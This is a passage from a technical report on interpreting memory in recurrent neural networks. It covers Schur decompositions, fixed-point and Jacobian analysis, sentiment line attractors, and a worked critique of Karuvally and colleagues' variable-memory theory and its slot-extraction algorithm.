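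Trained matrices almost never have three identical eigenvalues, but small differences don't make the eigenvectors much more useful. Suppose each Schur vector also feeds back to itself, with weights 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The matrix now has three eigenvectors, which are (1, 10, 50), (0, 1, 10) and (0, 0, 1) in Schur coordinates. All three lie within 12 degrees of q₃. An input of size 1 in the first slot has coordinates of about 51, −100 and 50 along the unit-length eigenvectors, and these contributions almost cancel. One step later, the input has moved to the second slot at full strength, but its eigenvector coordinates have dropped to 5.1, 0 and −5, as though the memory had collapsed. *Regimes and mechanisms of transient amplification in abstract and biological neural networks* gives the general rule that a matrix is more non-normal when its eigenvectors are more closely aligned.

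The same chain can also keep a running total. Adding its three slots gives 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, and the sum stays correct until the oldest input drops off the end. Goldman found that such networks can be tuned to integrate their inputs perfectly, so an accurate running total does not prove that a network sustains it by feedback.

### Where Schur vectors mislead

The two-unit repeat-copy network from the start of the report shows the method's limits. Its recurrent matrix has rows (−1, 3) and (0, 1), which is already triangular, so the two units themselves are a valid Schur basis. They describe the dynamics correctly: unit 2 holds its value and drives unit 1 with weight 3, while unit 1 feeds back to itself with weight −1. But each unit holds a mixture of the two stored inputs. Starting from the other eigenvector gives a different Schur basis that also mixes them. The slots in this network lie along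 (2, 1) and (1, 1), which aren't at right angles, so no orthonormal basis can line up with both.

This example also shows that the Schur decomposition is not unique. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* includes a warning that the modes can be reordered, and that those with equal eigenvalues can be rotated among themselves. Anyone making a claim about a particular Schur vector should therefore explain why they chose that order or show that the result holds under a different one.

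Even the amount of feedforward structure depends on the coordinates. *Extracting functionally feedforward networks from a population of spiking neurons* measures it as the off-diagonal share of the sum of squared entries of U. For the repeat-copy network, this share is 9/11, or 82%. In slot coordinates, the same network has a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This matrix is normal, so its share is zero. Non-normality therefore depends on the choice of basis. Ganguli and colleagues had a reason to choose the basis of units, because the noise in their model enters each unit independently.

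### What training produces

Orhan and Pitkow tested whether chains help networks learn a task. They started some networks with a chain as the recurrent matrix and others with a scaled identity or random orthogonal matrix. In one copy task, the network reads ten symbols and must reproduce them at the end of a 500-step sequence. Of the 462 runs that started from a chain, 46 reached the success criterion. None of the runs that started from a normal matrix did, out of 594 for each of the two types.

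Orhan and Pitkow then looked for chains that training had created by itself in networks that started from normal matrices. Each network learned either to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750 or to recognise a handwritten digit from its pixels in scrambled order. Training made the recurrent matrix non-normal in every successful network. They gave each network a single pulse of input, sorted the units by the time of their peak activity over the next 100 steps, and averaged the weights between units a given number of places apart in this order. Connections from earlier-peaking to later-peaking units were stronger on average than those in the other direction.

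Sorting units by peak time could favour forward connections even in a random network, so the comparison with untrained networks matters. Before training, the pattern was absent from the identity matrices and much weaker in the orthogonal ones. This is good evidence that training adds a chain-like tendency, but an average over many pairs of units doesn't identify slots. The method also orders the original units, so it could miss a chain whose links run between combinations of units, like the three-unit one above.

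Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, built the Schur form into the network. They trained Q, the diagonal part and the triangular part separately, with a penalty that kept the magnitudes of the eigenvalues close to 1. The diagonal part consisted of two-by-two rotation blocks, one for each pair of complex eigenvalues. The learned weights were therefore already in Schur coordinates, with no need to decompose a matrix after training.

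The structure depended on the task. When the network had to hold ten symbols for 200 steps and then repeat them, the triangular part was practically zero and the rotation angles spread out evenly, so the network had learned an orthogonal matrix. When it predicted the next character of English text, the triangular part had much more structure, including a weak but clear delay line from each Schur vector to the next. Kerg and colleagues conclude that rotations suit storage for later recall and that transient chains suit tasks that need continual computation on recent inputs.

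This seems to conflict with Orhan and Pitkow's copy runs, in which orthogonal starting matrices never succeeded. Differences in setup probably explain the conflict. Kerg and colleagues used a shorter delay, an optimiser that kept Q orthogonal, and an activation function that acts as the identity at the start of training and so leaves the rotations undistorted. Orhan and Pitkow also note that an earlier network built from rotations learned the 500-step task comfortably. A copy task therefore doesn't determine a single mechanism, and the learned coordinates also depend on the nonlinearity and the training method.

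Chains also matter less in gated networks, because a gated cell can hold a value without passing it along a chain. Orhan and Pitkow found a chain pattern in the recurrent weights that compute an LSTM's candidate values, but not in those of its input, forget and output gates. Initialising all of these matrices as chains gave no advantage over initialising them as orthogonal matrices in language modelling.

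### Fixed points and Jacobians

The methods so far analyze the recurrent matrix as if the network were linear. In a tanh network, the effect of a small change depends on the current state, because a saturated unit barely responds. Sussillo and Barak proposed in 2013 to find states that the network's update leaves unchanged and to study a separate linear approximation around each one. The update can be written as h(t) = F(h(t−1), u). The procedure has three steps.

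1. Hold the input u constant, often at zero, and choose many starting states that the network visits during its task. From each one, adjust h by gradient descent to minimise q(h) = ½‖F(h, u) − h‖², which measures how far the state would move in one step. The weights stay unchanged. If q reaches zero, h is a fixed point. If q is tiny but not zero, h is a slow point, where the network lingers.
2. At each of these points, compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every unit's new value with respect to every unit's old value. For a tanh network at a fixed point h*, this is W_hh with row i multiplied by 1 − (h*ᵢ)².
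3. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Jacobian. They describe small displacements from the point just as those of W_hh describe activity in a linear network. The left eigenvectors, scaled suitably, are the dual basis that reads off each displacement.

One unit with the update h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1)) shows how this differs from analysing W alone. The weight is 2, so a linear analysis predicts growth without limit. The search finds fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. At 0 the Jacobian is 2, so any small push drives the state away. At ±0.96 it is 0.17, so the state returns within a few steps after a small disturbance. The unit therefore stores one bit, the sign of the initial push.

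### A line for evidence and a subspace for "not"

The method gave its clearest results on language in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied Elman-type networks, GRUs and LSTMs trained on several sets of reviews, and found slow points arranged roughly along a line. Such a line attractor holds a continuous quantity, because the network returns to the line when pushed off it but stays where it is when moved along it.

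At points on the line, the Jacobian has an eigenvalue close to 1 whose eigenvector runs along the line, while most other directions decay quickly. The matching left eigenvector can be used to measure how far each word moves the state along the line. Positive words move the state one way, negative words the other, and neutral words hardly at all. The position on the line is therefore a running total of evidence, which the output layer uses to predict sentiment. This coordinate can be any combination of units, whereas Radford and colleagues had found sentiment in a single unit.

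Real networks only approximate such a line. At an eigenvalue of 0.99, about 37% of the evidence from a word remains after another 100 words, which is enough for many reviews. The line also stores much less than a shift register because it keeps only the total, so a network with only this line could not reproduce the third word it read.

Adding up the evidence from each word also fails for "not good". In a linear network, the response to two words is the sum of the responses to each, so "good" would add the same amount of evidence after "not" as after any other word. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current input, and compared it at ordinary states and at states just after modifier words such as "not" and "extremely".

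Modifier words push the state into a separate set of directions, the modifier subspace. This displacement changes how the network responds to the next words and fades after a few of them. Tanh makes this possible because a saturated unit barely responds to further input. For example, suppose "good" has the same small effect on units A and B, which drive the evidence line with weights 2 and −1. Normally, "good" moves the evidence up by 2 − 1 = 1. If "not" has saturated unit A, essentially only B's contribution of −1 remains, so "good" counts against the review. Other weights can cancel the saturated unit's constant activity.

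To measure how much this explained, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added modifier effects to a model that otherwise sums a fixed score for each word. The additions recovered more than 90% of the network's advantage over the simple sum. In this case, the evidence line stores information, and the modifier subspace changes what the network writes to that line.

### When most directions persist

Sentiment networks are easy to interpret because they have one slow direction and many fast ones. The linear solution to repeat copy with eight vectors of eight entries lacks this contrast. At its fixed point at zero, the Jacobian is W, which has 64 eigenvalues of magnitude 1, so selecting the directions that don't decay keeps all 64.

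As in the two-unit network, each eigenvector coordinate mixes the stored items, here all eight. Each eigenvalue also occurs eight times. Any combination of eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is another eigenvector, so a program returns an arbitrary set of them. The analysis correctly finds an eight-step cycle but doesn't show which part of the state holds which item. Karuvally and colleagues present their 2023 model as an extension of linearization to networks like this.

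Trained networks can have many slow directions even when the task requires little storage. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to compare two patterns presented one after the other. In 703 of them, each memory had its own fixed point. In another 534, the state at the end of the delay was still moving toward a fixed point unrelated to the memory. One such network had a single fixed point surrounded by many slowly decaying directions, and the state's path along these directions encoded the memory. Units that peaked at similar times were also more strongly connected, much like the chains that Orhan and Pitkow found. Listing the fixed points of such a network would show where its state settles long after the memory is lost.

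The coordinates needed to read a memory can also change when new input arrives. Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, trained 100-unit networks to remember the orientations of two lines shown in turn. Using principal components rather than Jacobians, they found the two orientations in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Many units changed their response to the first orientation when the second line appeared, which kept the new input from overwriting the memory of the first.

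The fixed points may also depend on details outside the task. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained networks to stay silent for a set delay and then respond. Some networks drifted past a line of slow points, while others followed a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state would repeat forever. Both produced the same kind of activity sequence during the trial and differed only after it. Requiring the network to be silent again for 30 milliseconds after its response made limit cycles much more common, and so did a higher learning rate. Anyone using fixed points to explain a computation should therefore check that the network's path during the task depends on them.

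Researchers still use the method for tasks where the answer is one of a few categories. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) applied it to networks that identify what a user wants, such as playing a song or booking a flight. As a network reads a sentence, its hidden state moves from a common starting region to one of several separate outer regions, one for each intent. These regions line up with the directions that the output layer reads. When some intents were rare in the training data, their regions were less distinct. The number and type of fixed points varied with the network's settings and with whether it was an LSTM or a GRU, so the regions and readout directions were a more consistent guide to the computation than the fixed points.

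## The variable-memory model of 2023

The eigenvectors of a repeat-copy network show its cycle but not where it stores each item. To find coordinates that show the items, Karuvally and colleagues started from their episodic memory theory, which factors the recurrent weights into a set of directions that hold items and a matrix Φ that specifies how the contents of each direction pass to the others.

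### From stored patterns to an Elman network

The factors come from older work on recall. A Hopfield network stores fixed patterns as low points of an energy surface. Its state moves to the nearest low point and stays there, so it recalls only one pattern. Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann (2023), in *General Sequential Episodic Memory Model*, added a delayed, slowly changing copy of the network's own activity. This signal reshapes the surface until the current low point disappears and a new one forms at the next pattern, so the network recalls a sequence.

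The model, GSEMM for short, has three groups of neurons. V_f is the activity of the feature neurons, which display the recalled pattern. V_h has one entry per stored pattern, and V_d is the delayed copy of the features. With two signal-strength parameters set to 1, the version that Karuvally and colleagues adapted for recurrent networks is:

T_f dV_f/dt = Ξ σ_h(V_h) − V_f

T_h dV_h/dt = Ξ† σ_f(V_f) + Φ′ᵀ Ξ† V_d − V_h

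T_d dV_d/dt = σ_f(V_f) − V_d

Each column of Ξ is one stored pattern, and Φ′ contains the strengths of the links from each pattern to the others. The functions σ_f and σ_h act on each entry separately. A larger T makes its group of neurons change more slowly.

The original GSEMM uses the transpose Ξᵀ where this version uses the pseudoinverse Ξ†. The transpose gives the right coefficients only for orthonormal patterns. The rows of the pseudoinverse form a dual basis, so the pseudoinverse works for any patterns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

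Three steps lead from these equations to an Elman network:

1. Set T_h and T_d to zero, so that the second and third groups react at once. Then V_d = σ_f(V_f). If σ_h leaves its input unchanged, the first equation needs only V_h = (I + Φ′ᵀ) Ξ† σ_f(V_f), where I is the identity matrix.
2. Set T_f to 1 and advance time in steps of 1. The first equation becomes V_f(t+1) − V_f(t) = Ξ V_h(t) − V_f(t). The two copies of V_f(t) cancel. Writing Φᵀ for I + Φ′ᵀ leaves V_f(t+1) = Ξ Φᵀ Ξ† σ_f(V_f(t)).
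3. Apply σ_f to both sides and write h for σ_f(V_f). The result is h(t) = σ_f(Ξ Φᵀ Ξ† h(t−1)).

If σ_f is tanh, this is an Elman network without bias or input, and its recurrent matrix is W_hh = Ξ Φᵀ Ξ†.

Karuvally and colleagues add the condition that this matrix has a norm of at most 1, so that it never lengthens a vector. That would rule out many of the networks they later trained, which have eigenvalues above 1, and even the two-unit repeat-copy network, whose matrix turns (0, 1) into (3, 1). The condition seems unnecessary, because step 3 works for a matrix of any norm.

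Losing the delay is more serious. GSEMM needs T_d to be much larger than the other two constants so that the network can settle into one pattern before the energy surface changes. *Memory flows* (2026) still characterizes the model by its fast and slow parts, and *Exponential Dynamic Energy Network for High Capacity Sequence Memory* (2025) also builds on stability at two timescales. An Elman network with T_d at zero has no slow part and moves on at every step. It keeps the algebra by which one pattern leads to the next in GSEMM, but lacks the mechanism that keeps the network in a pattern for a while.

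The algebra alone also provides very little information about any particular network. For any invertible Ξ, setting Φᵀ to Ξ⁻¹ W_hh Ξ gives a valid factorization of W_hh. *Episodic Memory Theory of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann), a workshop version from July 2023, acknowledges that each choice of memories gives a different Φ and that only the eigenvalues are common to all of them. Using the eigenvectors as memories is one such choice. The theory can therefore be tested only once it predicts a specific Φ.

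### From fixed patterns to slots

In GSEMM, the weights hold the contents of the patterns, which training or design fixes before the network runs. The network's coordinates along the columns of Ξ show which pattern is active. For example, if the network has three patterns and is recalling the second, the coordinates are close to (0, 1, 0).

The 2023 theory keeps the columns but stores the contents of memory in the state's coordinates. A state with coordinates (4, −1, 2) holds the numbers 4, −1 and 2, and each column is only a place to store one of them. In *Variable Memory*, Karuvally and Siegelmann describe this as giving up the assumption that memories exist before inference. The state in this model is almost always a blend, which the dual basis separates, whereas in a Hopfield network a blend of several patterns is usually a failed recall.

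The change works because a linear map acts on a coordinate the same way whatever its value. Weights that move a 4 from one direction to the next will also move a −1, so one set of weights can handle inputs that were not in the network's training data. Cognitive scientists call this ability variable binding, which means attaching an arbitrary value to a role so that a rule can refer to the role regardless of the value.

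An input vector has d entries, so a slot needs d directions. For s inputs, the basis Ψ has sd columns, and slot i consists of columns (i − 1)d + 1 through id. Karuvally and colleagues assume the network has at least sd dimensions. They also drop tanh by linearizing the network around a fixed point. For a network without bias, zero is a fixed point, and the Jacobian there is W_hh.

### Inputs first, then a rule

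The tasks have two phases. During the first s steps, the network receives one vector u(t) per step, and each of its d entries is −1 or 1. After that it receives only zeros and must produce

u(t) = f(u(t−1), u(t−2), …, u(t−s)) for t > s.

Each result becomes part of the history for the next step, so the network must keep updating its memory as it answers. Karuvally and colleagues chose this format as a simplified version of translation and text generation, where a model first reads and then writes. The format also lets an experimenter run the rule for as long as needed and check whether the network keeps following it.

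They require f to be linear and its results, like the inputs, to consist of −1s and 1s. In repeat copy, the simplest member of the family, f returns the oldest vector, u(t−s). They call the others compose copy.

### Building Φ block by block

In moving from GSEMM to these tasks, Karuvally and colleagues drop the transpose on Φ. Each row then belongs to a latent unit that receives, and each column to one that sends. With three slots, Φ consists of nine blocks, each a d-by-d matrix:

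| | From slot 1 | From slot 2 | From slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To slot 1 | 0 | I | 0 |
| To slot 2 | 0 | 0 | I |
| To slot 3 | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |

An identity block I copies a slot unchanged. Slot 1 receives the old contents of slot 2, and slot 2 receives those of slot 3. Nothing copies slot 1 any further, so its contents are lost unless the bottom row uses them. The bottom row writes the next vector of the sequence into slot 3. Since slot 3 holds the latest vector and slot 1 the oldest, the rule is

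f = F₃ u(t−1) + F₂ u(t−2) + F₁ u(t−3).

For any number of slots, only the last block row, which performs the composition, depends on f. This arrangement is called a block companion matrix, and it is the standard way to rewrite a rule that uses several previous steps as one that uses only the previous step.

In hidden-unit coordinates, W_hh is ΨΦΨ⁻¹ if the basis spans the whole hidden space. A larger network also has directions outside the slots. The readout W_r consists of the dual-basis rows for slot s, so the output at each step is the contents of that slot.

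For repeat copy, F₁ is the identity and the other F blocks are zero. Suppose that the network has three slots of two bits each, that the input weights write into slot 3, and that the inputs are (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1):

| Step | Input | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
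| 4 | none | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 5 | none | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

At steps 2 and 3, Φ also copies slot 1 into slot 3, but slot 1 is still empty, so this adds nothing to the new input. By step 4, the first input has reached slot 1, so Φ copies it back into slot 3. In general, t steps after the input phase, the input from step μ is in slot ((μ − t − 1) mod s) + 1.

### What a linear rule on bits can do

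The two restrictions on f are much stronger together than alone. Because f is linear, each bit of the result is a weighted sum c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … of the sd stored bits, and this sum must be −1 or 1 for every combination of stored bits.

Flipping a single stored bit xⱼ changes the sum by 2cⱼ or −2cⱼ. The sum is always −1 or 1, so it can change only by 0, 2 or −2, and cⱼ must be 0, 1 or −1. Suppose every stored bit has the same sign as its weight, with either sign allowed where the weight is zero. Each nonzero weight then adds 1 to the sum, so the sum equals the number of nonzero weights. Because the sum is −1 or 1, exactly one weight is nonzero.

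Every "composed" bit is therefore a copy of one stored bit, possibly with its sign flipped. Adding two bits is ruled out because the result can be 0 or 2, and averaging them is ruled out because the result can be 0. The rule "the latest value minus the one before" is also ruled out because it turns −1 followed by 1 into 2. Multiplying two bits, which is equivalent to exclusive-or, always gives −1 or 1, but it isn't linear. The argument assumes that all combinations of stored bits can occur, which they can because Karuvally and colleagues drew the inputs uniformly at random.

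The published task matrices are consistent with this. *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann, 2024) displays the f matrices of the four tasks, which have eight slots of eight bits. The colour key contains only the values 1, −1 and 0. The paper also defines f as a function from all vectors of 64 such bits to vectors of eight, and it follows from this definition that each row has one nonzero entry. The formula for repeat copy has exactly one nonzero entry per row.

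Both papers describe the second task as a linear composition of all the variables. Under the restrictions, each output bit can depend on at most one stored bit, so this can only mean that the task's eight output bits come from several slots.

The copying rows of Φ also have one nonzero entry each, so every latent unit gets its next value from exactly one latent unit. Because there are finitely many units, tracing a value back from unit to unit eventually leads to one already visited. The output of every task in the family therefore eventually repeats, and every nonzero eigenvalue of Φ has magnitude 1. This matches the spectrum Karuvally and colleagues give for their theoretical Φ, although a linear f without the restriction to bits would not guarantee this spectrum.

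The Fibonacci rule shows the difference. With two slots that each hold one number, the rows of Φ are (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the eigenvalues are about 1.62 and −0.62. In the 2024 paper, Karuvally and colleagues introduce their theory with a general version of this rule, in which each new vector is the sum of the previous s vectors. They didn't train networks on it, because its values soon grow too large for units with a bounded activation function.

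The theory's Φ can describe addition and any other linear rule, but the trained tasks require only storage, rearrangement and sign changes. The October 2023 paper illustrates the theory by adding arbitrary numbers, an operation that its own tasks exclude. Success on these tasks is good evidence that a network can route stored bits to the right places, but not direct evidence that it can combine two stored values into a new one.

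### Dropping what no rule will read

Some rules don't need every bit in every slot. For example, with three slots of two bits each, a rule might set the new first bit to the first bit from three steps ago, and the new second bit to the second bit from two steps ago with its sign flipped. This rule reads the second bit in slot 2 and doesn't use it after it moves to slot 1. The latent unit that holds the second bit in slot 1 can therefore be removed, leaving five of the original six units.

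The eigenvalues separate in the same way. The three units for first bits form a loop of three steps, with eigenvalues at 0° and ±120°. The two units for second bits reverse their signs every two steps and so repeat every four, which gives eigenvalues at ±90°. The unused unit contributes an eigenvalue of zero, so its direction vanishes after one step. The full Φ therefore has the same five persisting directions as the smaller one.

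Karuvally and colleagues propose that trained networks learn the smaller version, which they call the optimized basis. They define it with a mask that keeps or removes each latent unit. The mask must keep as few units as possible without lowering the rank of Φ, which is the number of independent directions in its output. In the example, Φ has rank 5, and removing the unused unit leaves a five-by-five matrix of rank 5.

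This definition does not always do what they intend. Consider three slots of one bit each and a rule that simply repeats the latest bit:

| | From slot 1 | From slot 2 | From slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To slot 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To slot 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| To slot 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only slot 3 matters, because it supplies its own next value. But the definition keeps all three slots, because the rank of Φ is 2 and keeping any two slots gives a matrix of rank 1. The rank of Φ reflects a single step, while a useless bit in slot 2 takes two steps to disappear, passing through slot 1 first. Repeatedly removing units that nothing reads solves the problem, because once slot 1 is removed, nothing reads slot 2 and it is removed too.

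Suppose f uses each of the d bit positions exactly once, as in the five-unit example. For each position, repeated removal then keeps the slots from the one f reads up to slot s. Karuvally and colleagues likewise found that, in the basis for their second task, each dimension travels only as far as the computation requires. The Φ that remains after removal only rearranges bits and flips some signs.

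This also makes sense of a condition in the 2024 paper, that f should conserve the volume of the state space so that sequences neither grow nor shrink. An unread unit loses its contents at the next step, which reduces the volume of the full space to zero. With all sd units included, the condition would therefore allow only rules that read every bit from the oldest slot. In the reduced basis, rules that read other slots can satisfy it too.

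### Why the theory leaves out the input weights

The theory specifies the recurrent weights and the readout but not the input weights, W_uh. In July 2023, Karuvally and colleagues proposed setting W_uh to the basis vectors of slot s, so that each new input enters that slot. By October they had withdrawn the general proposal, although their worked example of repeat copy still uses it.

The July version compares the repeat-copy network with a short program that rotates a list by one place and then overwrites one entry with the new input. A recurrent network instead adds the input to what its recurrent weights produce. For repeat copy, the effect is the same because the slot that receives the input is empty. Most other rules start producing results before the slots are full, so adding and overwriting can have different effects.

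The five-unit example goes wrong at step 3. The inputs are again (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). When the third input arrives, the first is in slot 2. The rule flips the second bit of the first input from −1 to 1 and writes the result into slot 3. Slot 3 should hold (−1, 1) but holds (−1, 2). Two steps later, the second bit of the output is −2 when it should be −1.

The input weights would have to write the new vector and also cancel the premature result of f. Karuvally and colleagues conclude that these conflicting requirements make a linear form intractable. For this rule, no linear network of any size can produce the required outputs exactly, which is a stronger claim than theirs. The second bit of the first input must not affect any output after the input phase, since the rule never uses it, but the second bit of the last input must keep affecting the outputs forever. A linear network with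 constant weights can't do both, because it responds to both inputs in the same way, only at different times.

A tanh network doesn't have this limitation, because its response to an input depends on its current state. If a trained network solves such a task exactly, it must use the nonlinearity to fill its slots correctly. Karuvally and colleagues regard the missing input weights as harmless, because W_uh has no further effect once the inputs stop. That is reasonable for predicting how a network maintains and recycles its items after that. But for rules that use anything newer than the oldest item, the linear theory can't explain how the right items got into the slots.

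## Computing the variable-memory basis from trained weights

The 2023 theory builds the weights from a given set of slots. Training produces W_hh and W_r but no list of slots, so anyone studying a trained network has to work out the slots from the weights. Karuvally and colleagues proposed a short algorithm that takes one slot from the readout and finds the others by applying the recurrent weights to it. The algorithm is exact on repeat copy if the slots are orthogonal. On other networks, it can produce a tidy interaction matrix even when it misidentifies what the network has stored.

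### The algorithm

The algorithm treats the network as linear, with W_hh as its recurrent matrix. For a network with bias, Karuvally and colleagues replace W_hh with the Jacobian at a fixed point, and the hidden state with its displacement from that point.

1. **Take slot s from the readout.** In the theory, W_r extracts the contents of slot s, so the algorithm sets Ψ_s to the pseudoinverse W_r†. If the network has a single output, this is W_r written as a column and divided by its squared length.
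2. **Propagate it.** Whatever is in slot s moves to slot s − 1 at the next step, then to slot s − 2, and so on. The algorithm therefore sets Ψ_k = W_hh^(s−k) Ψ_s for every earlier slot k.
3. **Remove transient directions.** From each Ψ_k, subtract its projection onto the eigenvectors of W_hh whose eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. Activity along these eigenvectors dies out, so they have no part in long-term storage.
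4. **Fill the remaining space.** Run the network, subtract from each hidden state the part that the slots account for, ΨΨ†h, and apply principal component analysis to what is left. The resulting directions form Ψ⊥.
5. **Rewrite the state and the weights.** The contents of the slots are Ψ†h, and the interaction matrix is Φ_learned = Ψ†W_hhΨ.

In a network with 128 units and eight slots of eight entries each, Ψ is 128 by 64, Φ_learned is 64 by 64, and up to 64 directions remain for Ψ⊥.

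The published formulas contain slips. In 2023, Karuvally and colleagues correctly computed the contents as Ψ†h (they write the dual basis as Ψ*), but their listing for step 4 subtracts Ψ†h from h, a vector of a different length. In 2024, Karuvally and colleagues corrected the subtraction to use ΨΨ†h, but they also used ΨΨ†h to display the contents. This expression converts the slot contents back into unit values, and it returns h if the slots span the whole hidden space.

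### A network with three units

Consider a linear repeat-copy network with three slots of one number each. Its recurrent matrix is

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 8/9 | −1/9 | −4/9 |
| To unit 2 | −4/9 | −4/9 | −7/9 |
| To unit 3 | −1/9 | 8/9 | −4/9 |

and its readout is W_r = (2, −1, 2)/3. The readout has length 1, so its pseudoinverse has the same three entries, and ψ₃ = (2, −1, 2)/3.

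Multiplying by W_hh gives ψ₂. Its first entry is (8·2 + 1·1 − 4·2)/27 = 9/27, and the whole vector is (1, −2, −2)/3. Multiplying again gives ψ₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3. A third multiplication returns ψ₃, which confirms that the network cycles through three slots. All the eigenvalues have magnitude 1 and the slots span the whole space, so steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary.

Suppose the hidden state is (−1, 5, −1)/3. The three slots are orthonormal, so dot products are enough to read their contents:

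- Slot 1 holds (−2 + 10 + 1)/9 = 1.
- Slot 2 holds (−1 − 10 + 2)/9 = −1.
- Slot 3 holds (−2 − 5 − 2)/9 = −1.

If this is the state at the end of the input phase, the inputs were 1, −1 and −1, in that order. With input weights equal to ψ₃, the full run looks like this:

| Step | Input | Units | Slots 1, 2, 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, −1, 2)/3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | (−1, −1, −4)/3 | 0, 1, −1 | −1 |
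| 3 | −1 | (−1, 5, −1)/3 | 1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| 4 | none | (−1, −1, 5)/3 | −1, −1, 1 | 1 |
| 5 | none | (−1, −1, −1) | −1, 1, −1 | −1 |

At step 5 all three units have the same value, yet the slots still hold the sequence in order.

### Adding a unit that forgets

Adding a fourth unit to the example shows what steps 3 and 4 do. Suppose this unit keeps half of its old value at each time step, adds the contents of slot 3, and feeds into neither the other units nor the readout. The first propagation now gives (1, −2, −2, 3)/3 and the second gives (2, 2, −1, 1.5)/3. The direction (0, 0, 0, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5, so step 3 removes the last entry of each vector and leaves the same three slots as before. In step 4, everything the slots don't explain lies along the fourth unit, so this is the only direction in Ψ⊥.

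In the combined basis, the recurrent matrix is

| | From slot 1 | From slot 2 | From slot 3 | From Ψ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To slot 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To slot 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To slot 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To Ψ⊥ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The zeros in the last column show that the extra unit never affects the stored items, and the 1 in the bottom row shows that it receives a copy of slot 3. Without step 3, the slot-to-slot part of the table would also wrongly show slot 1 sending about 0.06 of its contents to itself and 0.11 to slot 2.

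Step 3 can distort a slot because it uses a perpendicular projection, and eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. Suppose (1, 1) is a persistent direction and (1, 0) is a transient one. The vector (3, 1) equals (1, 1) + 2(1, 0). Subtracting its projection onto (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which equals (1, 1) − (1, 0) and so still has a transient component. Isolating the persistent part, (1, 1), requires the dual basis of the eigenvectors.

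The cutoff at magnitude 1 is also strict. Activity along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.999 keeps about 90% of its size over 100 steps, the longest stretch on which Karuvally and colleagues trained their networks, but step 3 discards that direction. If a repeat-copy network needs 64 directions and one falls just under the cutoff, the algorithm has to fit 64 slot vectors into 63 dimensions.

### Reading roles from the rewritten matrix

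Φ_learned has the same layout as the theoretical Φ, so identity blocks one place to the right of the diagonal indicate that the network is storing numbers. The last block row contains the composition rule. Its nonzero entries identify which stored numbers go into the next output, and the signs and sizes of those entries determine how the numbers are combined.

Karuvally and colleagues interpreted their trained networks this way. In the repeat-copy matrix, slots 1 to 7 each receive the contents of the next slot, and slot 8 receives those of slot 1. In the matrix for the second task, the last block row draws on several slots, and the entries the rule does not use are missing.

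Readers need to check whether a published matrix is transposed. The October 2023 paper defines Ψ*W_hhΨ as the transpose of Φ_learned, although its theoretical Φ has receiving units in the rows. Transposing a cyclic shift reverses it, so confusing the two orientations would make the items appear to move from slot 1 towards slot 8. For the plots of slot contents, Karuvally and colleagues rescaled the activity in each slot to a standard deviation of 1 before assigning colours, so the plots show which pattern each slot holds but not how strongly.

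Karuvally and colleagues also suggest editing a network by changing individual entries of the rewritten matrix, Φ_learned, to repair a fault in storage or in the computation of f. For example, changing one entry from 1 to −1 and converting back with W_hh = ΨΦΨ⁻¹ would make the three-unit network flip the sign of each item it returns to slot 3. In the standard basis, this edit changes all nine weights.

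### Identity blocks that appear by construction

The identity blocks are weaker evidence for storage than they seem, because step 2 *defines* Ψ_k as W_hh Ψ_(k+1). If the resulting vectors are linearly independent, W_hh must map each slot from s down to 2 to the one before it, so the columns for those slots will contain shifted identity blocks whatever the network does.

Take two units that each feed back only to themselves, with weights 1.5 and 1.2, and a readout that adds them. The algorithm gives ψ₂ = (0.5, 0.5) and ψ₁ = (0.75, 0.6), and the rewritten matrix is

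| | From slot 1 | From slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To slot 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| To slot 2 | −1.8 | 0 |

The two units in this network never affect each other, and nothing keeps successive inputs apart. Yet the second column looks like perfect storage, as if slot 2 passed its contents to slot 1. The problem shows only in the first column, where repeat copy requires 0 and 1.

For repeat copy, the informative part of the matrix is the first block column, which shows whether an item that has passed through all the slots returns to slot s unchanged. The other informative test is to decode hidden states and compare the results with the inputs, which the algorithm never uses. Karuvally and colleagues also did this, and it is better evidence than the identity blocks.

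### Why W_hh cannot determine the slots alone

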